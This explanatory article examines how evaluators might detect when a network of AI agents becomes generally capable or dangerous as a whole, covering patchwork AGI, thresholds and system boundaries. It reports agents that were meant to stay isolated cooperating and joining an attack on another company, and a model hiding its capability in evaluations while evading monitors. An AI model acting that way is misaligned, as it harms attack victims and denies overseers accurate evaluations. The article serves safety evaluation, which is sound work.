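# Detecting when a network of AI agents becomes generally capable or dangerous as a whole

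## The problem of recognizing capability that belongs to a network

A network of AI agents is a group of AI systems that pass one another tasks, information and tools. Such a group may be able to do things that none of its members can do alone. Detecting collective capability means finding out, by testing or observation, when a network has gained such abilities and how far they extend. Most AI safety methods were developed for a single model, which its developer trains and then tests to decide whether to release it. When an ability depends on the connections between several models, perhaps with different owners, there is no obvious thing to test or time to test it.

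### Agents, tools and protocols

A language model by itself turns text into more text. An agent is a model that a program runs in a loop, with tools, memory and instructions, so that it can act over many steps. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport describes how the program prompts the model for the next step, carries it out, and prompts the model again, each time with a description of what has happened so far. That description soon grows unwieldy, so the program stores the results, which is a simple form of memory, and tries to produce a usable summary at each turn. Many agents also keep notes or files that outlast the task, so what an agent can do may depend on what it wrote down days earlier.

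Tools are whatever the program can operate on the model's behalf, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Much of an agent's ability comes from its tools. Without access to a payment account, for example, a model can explain how to book a flight but can't book it.

Agents can also call on other agents. An orchestrator is an agent or program that splits up a task and assigns the pieces. A company that owns all the agents involved can connect them however it likes, but agents from different companies need shared conventions. Two that come up often are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting AI systems to data and tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), for exchanges between agents. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) take the arrival of such standards as a sign that agents will soon trade with one another in an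 economic layer of their own. They add that perhaps no single party could see the state of the whole, since many different users and organizations would control the participants.

An agent network is any set of agents that affect one another through messages, shared files, tools or payments, whether or not anyone designed them as one system. Some networks are built deliberately, as when OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on one mathematical problem in 2026. *It’s the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) cites that case while arguing that people can keep track of perhaps ten agents at most. Other networks form by accident. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another began cooperating in July 2026. They reached milestones they could not have reached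 alone, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI models, had OpenAI's cooperation and more than a thousand transcripts, but there was so much material that its investigators had to hand much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

That network had one owner, but Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects agents from different people and organizations to interact routinely, mostly out of human sight. The paper argues that asking whether a single model behaves well is then too narrow. Asking what a single model can do is too narrow for the same reason.

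### The patchwork hypothesis

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, December 2025), a paper from a group at Google DeepMind, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system able to perform any task that humans can routinely perform. Most safety work has assumed that AGI would first appear as one system from one developer. The paper describes an alternative called patchwork AGI, in which general capability first appears in a group of agents that have complementary skills but are not generally capable individually.

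In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, four agents together produce a financial analysis report. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to gather material, and B searches for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specializes in reading documents, extracts key figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the market context to analyze trends. A then combines the results into a summary. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that the group has a capability for financial analysis that none of the four agents has individually.

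The conclusion from this example depends heavily on what "alone" means. B may lack only D's code interpreter. A single capable model with all four sets of tools could very likely write the report without help. In that case, the group has combined access that someone had divided among its members, which is a weaker finding than a new ability. The division can still be real and lasting, because tools cost money and permissions depend on ownership. An evaluator has to decide whether to compare the network with its members as they are or with what one member could do if properly equipped, and the two comparisons can give opposite answers.

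Tomašev and colleagues describe a transition to a patchwork AGI that could be gradual, as skills accumulate, or abrupt, if someone introduces an orchestrator that is better at matching tasks to agents and tools. They also allow for a patchwork with no orchestrator, in which agents find one another and borrow or buy the skills they lack. The patchwork may also include people, who can supply legal standing, an established relationship of trust, or physical labor while doing a narrow job, perhaps with no idea of its wider purpose. The network remains sparse while the cost of connecting agents is high, but if common standards bring that cost close to zero, it could grow dense faster than anyone builds safeguards. Whether general AI will arrive this way is a separate question from how anyone would notice if it did. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a patchwork AGI that arose spontaneously might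 go unrecognized for a time.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argued that general intelligence could take the form of comprehensive AI services, a growing collection of task-focused systems, some of which coordinate the others. Drexler pictured the space of possible tasks as a surface and each service as a tile on it. A broad service is a large tile, and a gap is a service that nobody has built yet. To handle a request, the system finds the nearest tile. Drexler meant this largely as a safer alternative to building a single self-improving agent, but the picture is also useful for detection because it separates two ways a collection can become more general, by adding services or by getting better at sending tasks to the services it has. The second requires no new specialist, so counting agents would not reveal it.

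Ngo (2020), in *AGIs as collectives*, considered many AIs, perhaps copies of one another, that cooperate as people do. He compares them to humans, who became a problem for chimpanzees because millions of humans shared a culture that made them far more capable together, rather than because of one clever human. Each member of Ngo's collective is already generally intelligent, so an adequate test of any one of them would have detected general capability before the collective formed, whereas every member of a patchwork could pass as harmless. The 1,200 agents in METR's investigation came from a handful of models and did broadly similar work, so they look more like Ngo's collective than like the four agents with their financial report. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that systems of coordinated agents are a foreseeable route to AGI.

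### Three proposed signals

A revised version of *Distributional AGI Safety* names three things to watch for signs that a network has become generally capable: the hardest tasks that the best coalitions can do, how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities, and the consolidation of stable clusters in the interaction graph. A coalition is any subset of the network's components working together on a task. The interaction graph maps the network, with components as points and their exchanges as links.

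The hardest tasks that coalitions of agents can do are the closest measure of a network's capability, but finding the best coalition is difficult because there are so many to test. Four agents can form 11 different groups of two or more, and twenty can form more than a million (n agents can form 2ⁿ − n − 1). In a network of 1,200 agents, nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of the possible groups. A measurement therefore gives the performance of the best coalition found so far, and the true figure may be higher.

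If new collaborations produce new abilities at a rising rate, that would suggest that skills in the network are combining and that more new abilities will follow. A falling rate might mean that the members have few new abilities left to gain from one another. Measuring the rate requires a fixed list of abilities and a rule for what counts as new. Otherwise, a network that takes on more kinds of work because it has more customers will seem to have become more capable.

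An observer with access to the traffic can look for clusters without giving the network any tasks, but clusters are the least direct evidence of the three. Agents that process a payroll every night would form a very stable cluster that is no sign of general capability or danger. A highly capable coalition that assembles for one afternoon might leave hardly a trace. Tomašev and colleagues say that methods for finding such groups come from the study of human social networks and may need extending, because agents can be copied, deleted and restarted, or can create proxies and sub-agents. They would pay most attention to sudden jumps in problem-solving that coincide with growing resources and closer coordination. Combining the evidence this way seems sensible, since it would rule out the payroll cluster, which would show no jump in problem-solving.

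The paper proposes these signals but does not test them on a working network or set values at which they should cause concern. It acknowledges that many of its measures are "yet to be fully developed in practice" and presents its framework as meant for a future, large-scale web of agents.

### Capability and propensity

A system's capability is what it can do, while its propensity is what it tends to do in given circumstances. For a single model, evaluators assess capability through elicitation, which means trying to bring out the model's best performance, and they study propensity by observing what the model does without steering it. In a network, both depend partly on how the agents are connected and what incentives they have.

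*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay by Bariach with Harry Law (2026), contains a parable that illustrates the difference between capability and propensity, though it serves another purpose in the essay. A hundred fishing boats leave harbor and hear on the radio that whales are about. Ninety turn back, while ten carry on and come home with a catch. The essay's question is how many will turn back next time. The fleet's capability is the same as it was the day before, but its propensity to fish near whales is shifting. The cause is the reward for fishing in the shared waters, which inspecting any one captain would not reveal. The essay concludes that a collection of aligned agents, meaning agents that act in accordance with human values, need not make an aligned collective.

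METR's case shows both capability and propensity. The agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, which shows capability, and about 700 of them joined an attack they recognized as outside their assigned tasks, which shows propensity. If the agents had pooled the same knowledge but declined to use it, the capability would still have existed, but it would have been much harder to see.

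Ordinary traffic shows only the minimum a network can do, because a network that has never done something may be unable to do it or may never have had a reason to. It is safer to set thresholds on capability than on propensity, meaning what the network tends to do, because a new owner or incentive can change propensity quickly. But propensity still affects measurements of capability. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to adjust their behavior to stay just under any fixed trigger. If they do, a low reading could come from a weak network or from a strong one that is holding back.

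### From the question to a measurement

Recognizing a capable network takes five steps, which the financial report example illustrates. An evaluator must first define the threshold. "Can produce a financial report" is too vague, but something like "produces a report that an experienced analyst would accept, nine times in ten, within an hour and for less than $50" might be precise enough. Defining a threshold for general capability is far harder, because no one can work through everything covered by "any task that humans can routinely perform."

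The evaluator must then decide what belongs to the system. The four agents do, but the database of filings and the person who signs the report may matter as much as Agent C. Donald Hobson, commenting on Ngo's post, doubted that the line between one AI and several is natural. He suggested cutting every cable between two sets of computers to see whether both sides still show purposeful behavior. This is a reasonable thought experiment, but a poor way to test a live network that spans several companies, each of which sees only its own part.

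Once the network's boundary is defined, the evaluator can test its capability by running it, or estimate that capability from the network's parts if a full run would be too expensive or dangerous. The result can soon become outdated. If someone replaces Agent A with a better orchestrator, or Agent D accumulates a library of working scripts, the earlier result no longer describes the current network, so someone has to track these changes. Finally, someone must decide how much evidence is enough to raise an alarm, given the consequences of a false alarm and of a missed one.

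Mistakes made early in this sequence carry through to the end. An evaluator who leaves the orchestrator outside the boundary will test three specialists with nothing directing them, record a reassuring score, and then track that score for months without triggering an alarm.

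## What counts as crossing a threshold

A threshold for a network can concern generality or danger. A generality threshold is about how many kinds of task the network can do, and how well. A danger threshold is about one harmful ability, such as breaking into well-defended computers. A network could cross either one first. For example, agents that can take over a hospital's servers might be bad at most other tasks.

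### Definitions of general capability

In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed sorting AI systems by depth (how well they do a task compared with people) and breadth (how many kinds of task they can do at that level). *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives the cut-offs for depth. A "Competent" system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The 2023 scheme gave breadth only two values, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this and proposed five levels based on the range of tasks an agent has mastered. A graded scale suits networks better because a network that gains one specialist at a time would spend most of its history between narrow and general.

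*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten domains, following a standard theory of human intelligence, and each domain contributes 10% of the total score. GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. That result is more than a year old, but it shows how a total can hide a serious weakness. The paper warns that a system could score 90% overall while a form of amnesia made it useless for much ordinary work, so it recommends publishing the full profile of domain scores.

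*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) addresses the same weakness by changing how domain scores are combined. It treats general intelligence as adequacy in every domain and combines scores s₁ to sₙ with the generalized mean, ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p), where the exponent p controls how far strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, so nine perfect scores and a zero give 90%. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and the same scores give zero.

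Hendrycks and colleagues set the bar at one educated person rather than the pooled knowledge of all educated people. They are strict about how a system reaches that bar, so it may be harder for a network with plenty of specialists to reach than it sounds. If a system makes up for poor memory by searching documents or rereading a very long prompt, they call this a "capability contortion" and warn against mistaking it for real breadth. A network whose agents remember things by writing to shared files might therefore score close to zero for memory, even if the files worked well.

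Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also use ten categories, but they assess only what a system accomplishes, not how. They would test the whole system, including its tools, on unpublished tasks and compare it with a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education who did the same tasks with the same tools. A network's shared files would count in full. A network could therefore pass this test and fail the other, even if evaluators agreed about what it can do. Burnell and colleagues concede that testing whole systems makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on the software around it. This is hardly a drawback for a network, since the evaluator wants to measure the effect of the connections.

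Other definitions are economic. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use the term mainly for systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They also report that forecasts depend heavily on wording. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, but 2116 for full automation of labor, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines. Both dates now look late.

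Tomašev and colleagues suggest recognizing a patchwork AGI by two features: the network routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, and it does so across enough cognitive domains to count as general. Every member must also fall short of being general individually. OpenAI said "Welcome to the AGI era" when it launched GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If that model already counts as general, a network that includes it cannot be a patchwork AGI. An evaluator therefore has to choose a definition of "general" before checking for either feature, because the same definition must exclude each member and include the network.

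### Three agents and nine domains

Suppose a test covers nine domains and three agents each pass a different three. Agent X passes Portuguese, law and history, Y passes arithmetic, programming and statistics, and Z passes vision, hearing and navigation. An evaluator who takes the best score in each domain gets nine passes out of nine, although no agent passes more than three.

Suppose someone gives the network a Portuguese lease and asks what rent is due in the fourth year. If the orchestrator can only assign the whole job to one agent, the network fails, because X understands the clause that raises the rent with inflation but gets the sum wrong, and Y could do the sum but can't read the clause. If X can write the clause as a formula and send it to Y, the network succeeds. The members and the pooled score are the same in both cases.

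Such tasks are common. Nine domains form 36 pairs, and only nine of those pairs lie within a single agent's skills, so three quarters of the pairs need a handover. So do 81 of the 84 combinations of three domains. Handovers also reduce reliability. If X and Y each do their part correctly 95% of the time, and the message between them arrives complete and clear 90% of the time, the job succeeds only about 81% of the time.

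Some tasks may be impossible to divide among agents. Hendrycks and colleagues mention understanding a movie, which requires sight, hearing and working memory together. If one agent could only see and another could only hear, they might exchange notes on every scene, but they would probably miss a joke that depended on the timing of a glance.

A pooled score shows which skills exist somewhere in the network. A network can have a perfect pooled score but poor integrated ability, meaning that it does badly on tasks that each need several of those skills. A test of a network's generality therefore needs many tasks that cross domains, including some that no single agent could complete alone.

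### How companies word their danger thresholds

Developers of the most capable models publish frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), still in use in September 2026, defines two levels, "High" and "Critical", in each of three fields. A system that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

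| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to equipment, completes the whole production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and builds working attacks without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
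| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

Most of the original wording refers to "the model." OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its upper two risk tiers repeat much of the cyber and biological wording and also refer to "the model."

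The Preparedness Framework applies more widely than its thresholds suggest. It covers any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff use it, and significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model. That would include a network that OpenAI built on purpose. It is less clear whether the framework covers an accidental network, because a deployment triggers its rules, and nobody deployed the network of 1,200 agents that METR investigated. If customers connected agents from several companies, each developer could apply its framework correctly to its own agents without anyone examining the combined network.

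The threshold for AI self-improvement is the easiest to apply to groups. Its second Critical condition concerns the pace of progress, so it would apply whether one model or ten thousand agents had caused the acceleration. But OpenAI calls this condition a lagging indicator, and it would be met only after several months of very fast progress.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with frameworks of this kind, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It describes their thresholds as points at which specific AI capabilities would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, paired capability levels with required mitigations, as the research organization GovAI recounts in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*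 (2026), in effect since July 8, gives risk reports a large role and sets procedures for external review. A report on overall risk could suit networks better than a check before each release, since a network can change without a new release. It would help only if it covered what agents can do together.

### Safety buffers

Tests are imprecise, so a developer that waits for proof may act too late. A safety buffer is the gap between the capability level at which a developer acts and the higher level it is worried about. OpenAI uses the phrase "safety margins" and gives the example that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were.

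OpenAI took precautions with its unreleased model Astra before concluding that it had crossed a threshold. On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra. It paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. By then it had seen the model find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks.

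The same rule would work badly for a large network. There would be so many untested coalitions that an evaluator could almost never rule out a dangerous one, so the rule would almost always be triggered. A numerical margin seems more practical. For example, an evaluator might act once the best coalition found so far succeeds half as often as the threshold requires.

### A usable form for a network threshold

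A workable threshold for a network states a set of tasks T, a reliability r, a cost c, a time t, and how much human help the network may have. The network crosses the threshold if, for every task in T,

P(success within cost c and time t, with the stated human help) ≥ r.

T might contain only a few tasks for a danger threshold, but for generality it has to be a broad sample with many cross-domain tasks. In that case, the evaluator may require success on a stated share of the tasks instead of all of them. The evaluator also needs to state what human help is involved, because Tomašev and colleagues count a network that hires people for narrow jobs as a patchwork AGI only in a weaker sense.

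Reliability takes many runs to establish. Burnell and colleagues note that an AI system can give very different results when it repeats a complex task. To show with 95% confidence that a network succeeds at least nine times in ten on one task, an evaluator who allows no failures needs 29 successes in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

Changing the cost limit alone can move a network across a threshold. Suppose that one attempt at a programming task costs $5 and succeeds 30% of the time, that attempts are independent, and that the network can recognize a success by running the program's tests. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. A budget of $20 pays for four attempts and gives a 76% chance, while $35 pays for seven and gives 92%. If r is 90%, the network is below the threshold at $20 and above it at $35. The attempts can run in parallel, so the larger budget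 need not take more time. A supplier's price cut could also move the network across the threshold, since $20 would pay for seven attempts at $2.85 each. The extra attempts would help much less if the network couldn't recognize a success.

A new model can be both more reliable and cheaper to run. OpenAI tested Astra on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and reported that Astra ran code of its choice far more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol while producing much less text.

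OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity rules out human help ("without human intervention") but sets no budget. An attack that costs $200 to develop and one that costs $2 million could both meet it, although far more people can afford the first. Setting the budget c for a danger threshold therefore also means deciding which attackers to worry about.

### Latent, elicited and exercised capability

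The evaluator still has to say whether latent, elicited or exercised capability must reach r. Latent capability is the best performance anyone could get from the network. Elicited capability is what the network does in a test designed to bring out its best, and exercised capability is what it has done outside tests. Under the same conditions, latent capability is at least as high as the other two, but nobody can observe it directly. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use.

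Exercised capability can exceed what tests have shown because agents or their users may find an arrangement that nobody planned for, such as the accidental cooperation that METR investigated. Tests can also understate capability when a system deliberately underperforms. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform in evaluations without detection. OpenAI found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions, but this ability still makes a low score weaker evidence of low capability.

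*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticizes definitions like that of Hendrycks and colleagues for not stating whether performance in response to prompting is enough. The problem is worse for a network, where elicitation could include replacing the orchestrator, changing which agents communicate with each other, or adding an agent. If any change is allowed, almost every network has enormous latent capability, because someone could always add a better model. An evaluator who sets a threshold on latent capability therefore has to list the permitted changes.

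### Whether generality needs a threshold at all

*Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions of AGI that range from flexible intelligence about as reliable as a human's to outperforming the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. With so little agreement, there is a good case for tracking dangerous capabilities separately, without deciding whether a system is general. Even Hendrycks and colleagues, who do define AGI, separately define Pandemic AI (which can create pathogens able to cause a pandemic), Cyberwarfare AI, and Recursive AI (which can carry out all of AI research by itself). They say such systems could arrive before or after AGI. A network of specialized agents could be a formidable cyberweapon without being able to do most of what people do.

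Breadth still matters when nobody can foresee the harmful use. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it can identify a causal path to severe harm and build a test for it, among other criteria. This is a sensible way to choose tests, but it leaves out dangers nobody has thought of. The lists of tracked capabilities also change. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, while its Frontier Governance Framework covers harmful manipulation, with a risk tier that the company describes as exploratory. Many harmful plans consist largely of ordinary work, such as renting a building, writing to suppliers and fixing software. A network with broad abilities could carry out such plans even when no list includes them.

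Danger thresholds should probably come first, because evaluators can already write tests for them and companies have tied specific safeguards to them. But if a network does well on unfamiliar tasks that cross many domains, evaluators have good reason to look for dangers these thresholds don't cover, even if the network is below every one.

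## Deciding where the system begins and ends

An evaluator who has set a threshold must also decide which components belong to the system, and that choice can determine the result before testing begins. In the financial report example, the four agents depend on a database of company filings. If the evaluator leaves the database out, Agent B has nothing to search and the group fails. A boundary around the whole economy would include people, so the system could do everything people can do.

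A network of AI agents has no natural boundary. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al.) uses "permeability" to mean how much events in an agent economy can affect the human economy, and vice versa. With full permeability, the agents are taking part in the human economy, and current trends point toward something fairly close to that. The evaluator therefore has to choose a boundary, and there are at least five ways to do so, each with its own data requirements and blind spots.

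### Common ownership

The simplest boundary groups all the agents that belong to one person or company, which requires a register of owners. Tomašev and colleagues propose one for agent markets. It would give every agent a cryptographic identifier tied to its owner's verified legal identity, and any agents it helps to create would be tied to the same owner. Grouping agents by developer gives different results, since thousands of companies may run agents built on one developer's model.

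Drawing the boundary by ownership is useful for assigning responsibility, and company law already treats a firm as a single body for that purpose. But ownership has little to do with capability. If Agents A, B, C and D belonged to four companies, this boundary would split a working team into four systems. It would also put a company's payroll and customer service agents in one system even if they never exchanged a message.

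### Dense clusters in the interaction graph

Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for stable clusters of agents, which they call "intelligence cores". Finding them requires a record of which agents interact. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) built a graph of interactions on Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents. Each comment became a link from the commenter to the post's author, and each reply a link to the commenter it answered. The study then used the Louvain algorithm, which regroups agents step by step to raise a score called modularity.

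Modularity compares the links inside each cluster with the number expected if every agent kept the same number of links but had them with random partners:

Q = Σ [L/m − (d/2m)²]

The sum runs over the clusters. Here m is the number of links in the whole network, L is the number inside the cluster, and d is the total of its members' link counts.

Two triangles of agents joined by one link have seven links in all. Each triangle has three internal links. Two of its members have two links each and the third has three, so d = 7. Each triangle contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.18, for a total of about 0.36. Putting all six agents in one cluster gives 7/7 − (14/14)² = 0, so the algorithm would keep the triangles as separate clusters.

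*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reported a modularity of 0.352 for Moltbook, almost the same as for the two triangles, and took it as a sign of fairly weak division into communities. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, consider values above 0.3 or 0.4 to be usually a clear sign of real clusters, but only meaningful in comparison with a random network of the same size. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) made such a comparison and found modularity well above that of randomly rewired networks. Moltbook therefore probably has real clusters, although these, like the payroll cluster, may not indicate capability.

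Small clusters can also disappear inside larger ones. Fortunato and Barthélemy describe a ring of 30 groups, each with five fully connected members and a single link to the next group. Treating each group as its own cluster gives a modularity of 0.876, but merging neighboring groups into pairs gives 0.888, so an algorithm that maximizes modularity wrongly merges them. In a network with m links, even groups with hardly any outside links can be merged if they have fewer than about √(m/2) internal links. For a million links, that limit is about 707, so two fully connected teams of 38 agents, with 703 links each, could be reported as one cluster. Analysts can address this by looking inside each cluster for smaller ones.

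Copying an agent can distort the score. Suppose the agent at one end of the link between the triangles is copied, the copy works with all three agents in the other triangle, and the old link disappears. If the copy counts as a separate agent, the network splits into unconnected groups of three and four, with a modularity of 0.44. If the copy and the original count as one agent, the same activity scores 0.17 at best. Counting them as one makes sense if they share a memory, since each can use what the other learns. Otherwise, it is probably more accurate to count them separately.

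Restarts cause a different error. Suppose all six agents in the original network restart every night under new names. Each day's graph still scores 0.36, because modularity depends only on the links. But a search for stable clusters, which compares membership from day to day, would find none. An observer who combined a week of records would count 42 agents, and the highest-scoring division would have seven clusters, one for each day, with the triangles merged. Tracking agents by their memory files, passwords and tools would probably work better than tracking them by name. Even small errors in matching agents could matter, since modularity is very sensitive to individual links, according to the review *Community detection in graphs* (2009).

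### Weak interaction with the rest

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, imagined a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. The temperature at first varies from cubicle to cubicle. After several hours it is nearly even within each room but may still differ a lot between rooms, and after several days it is nearly the same everywhere. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the long-run changes.

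To apply this to agents, an evaluator would estimate how strongly each component affects every other one, arrange the estimates in a matrix so that the large values form blocks, and choose a value below which an effect counts as weak. Each block is then a candidate system. The right blocks depend on the period considered, which can be set to the threshold's time limit. A team that receives outside information once a day is nearly self-contained for a one-hour task, but not for a month-long project. The main danger is measuring an effect's strength by the volume of traffic, since a single message containing an administrator's password could matter more than a million routine ones.

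A Markov blanket is a more formal version of the same idea. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) defines it as a set of variables b that makes the inside x and the outside y independent of each other once b is given:

P(x, y | b) = P(x | b) P(y | b)

If a team of agents could reach the outside world only through one gateway, a complete record of the gateway's traffic might serve as the team's Markov blanket. An observer with that record would learn nothing more about the team by studying the outside world.

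Researchers disagree about whether Markov blankets are real boundaries, like the edge of a cell, or only modeling devices, a dispute that *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) discusses. A bigger problem for detection is that blankets may be so common that finding one does little to single out a system. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) argues that essentially all physical systems have them. An obvious edge can also fail to be a blanket. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) tested simulated self-copying spots and found that the concentration at a spot's boundary accounted for only about a fifth of the nonlinear dependence between inside and outside.

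Critics also say the method is unsuitable for systems that vary a lot or exchange material with their surroundings. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) argues that newer mathematics based on a system's path over time resolves several of the objections. A network that gains and loses agents every hour would still be hard to handle.

### Shared goals

The philosophers List and Pettit argued in 2011 that a group such as a company can be an agent, with beliefs and aims distinct from its members'. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies their theory to AI, using fully automated corporations as its example. It contrasts such groups with agent economies, where individual decisions combine to produce an outcome without anyone pursuing a common aim. On this view, the system's boundary goes around whatever acts as one agent.

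*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently, which can be tested by experiment. In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares, and there is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right. If the experimenter lowers that chance to 10% and the mouse has time to learn, it starts going left. A thermostat isn't an agent by itself, because it would behave the same way if someone replaced its heater with a cooler.

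The full procedure requires a list of variables and the ability to change how each one works. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and records which decisions adapt. The experimenter then cuts a variable off from its consequences to see whether the agent values it for its own sake or only as a means. The procedure assigns decisions that serve the same goal to the same agent, so it merged a human and a robot that shared a goal into one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error, although someone looking for a collective might want that result. The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes.

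In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) extend this approach to groups. They count a group as a collective agent if treating it as one predicts how it behaves. They simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They then altered the citizens' preferences and tried to predict each country's choice as if the country were a single agent. Compared with a forecast that nothing would change, their error was 88.6% lower when the median vote won, 95.0% lower under a more elaborate voting system, and 9.3% higher when one randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone.

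So the voting rule strongly affected whether a country acted like one agent. In a network of AI agents, a new orchestrator might create or dissolve a group agent even if the members stayed the same. But a group can be highly capable without a common goal, so drawing the boundary around group agents could miss a dangerous network whose members only trade with one another.

### The smallest coalition that can still do the task

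The last approach starts with everything the network uses to pass a threshold of the kind described in the previous section. The evaluator removes one component and tests the network again. If the network still passes, that component stays out. The evaluator repeats this until removing any remaining component would make the network fail. In the financial report example, the evaluator might find that B can read the filings well enough without C, which would leave A, B, D and the database.

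This boundary is based on capability, but finding it takes a lot of testing. If each test requires 29 successes in a row to establish 90% reliability, testing the removal of each of 20 components could take 580 runs. The result can also depend on the order of removal. For example, a network with two code interpreters may be able to lose either one but not both, so it has two minimal coalitions. Removing components one at a time may also miss an even smaller coalition. Dividing credit among the members, for example with Shapley values, is a separate problem.

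The evaluator also needs a rule for background conditions, since removing the electricity would stop any network. A sensible rule is to leave out whatever the comparison system also has. If the network is compared with a human analyst who has a computer and internet access, electricity and the public web need not count as components.

### Four hard cases

| Boundary | People hired for narrow jobs | Copies that never communicate | Agents linked only by shared files | A market of strangers |
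|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common ownership | Outside | Together if they have the same owner | Together if they have the same owner | Split by owner |
| Dense clusters | Usually outside | Separate | Missed unless file access counts as a link | Temporary clusters at most |
| Weak interaction | Usually outside | Separate, once the shared model is accounted for | Together if the files strongly affect their work | Depends on the period |
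| Shared goals | Outside if they don't know or adapt to the goal | Usually separate | Together if they adapt toward one goal | Usually no single agent |
| Smallest coalition | Inside if the task needs them | One copy, or several if the task needs many attempts | Includes the necessary files and agents | Whoever the task requires, plus the means of finding them |

**People hired for narrow jobs.** On the website RentAHuman, AI agents can search for workers, post a paid task, accept an applicant, inspect evidence of the work and release the payment, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026). *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) reports that the jobs have included taking a photograph and attending a meeting in person. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined 303 tasks on the site and traced 32.7% of them to automated channels. That study covers one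 site at one moment, and an automated posting could come from a person's simple script rather than an AI agent.

A photographer who sends one picture for $20 hardly appears in the interaction graph, yet the task may be impossible without that picture. Only the smallest coalition reliably includes the photographer. Since almost any photographer would do, it makes sense to count the role, rather than the individual, as the component. Even the weaker sense of patchwork AGI requires the agents to set the objectives and coordinate the work, according to Tomašev and colleagues. An evaluator could check this by giving the human jobs to strangers who know nothing about the wider task. If the network then fails, the original workers were probably contributing more than their job descriptions covered.

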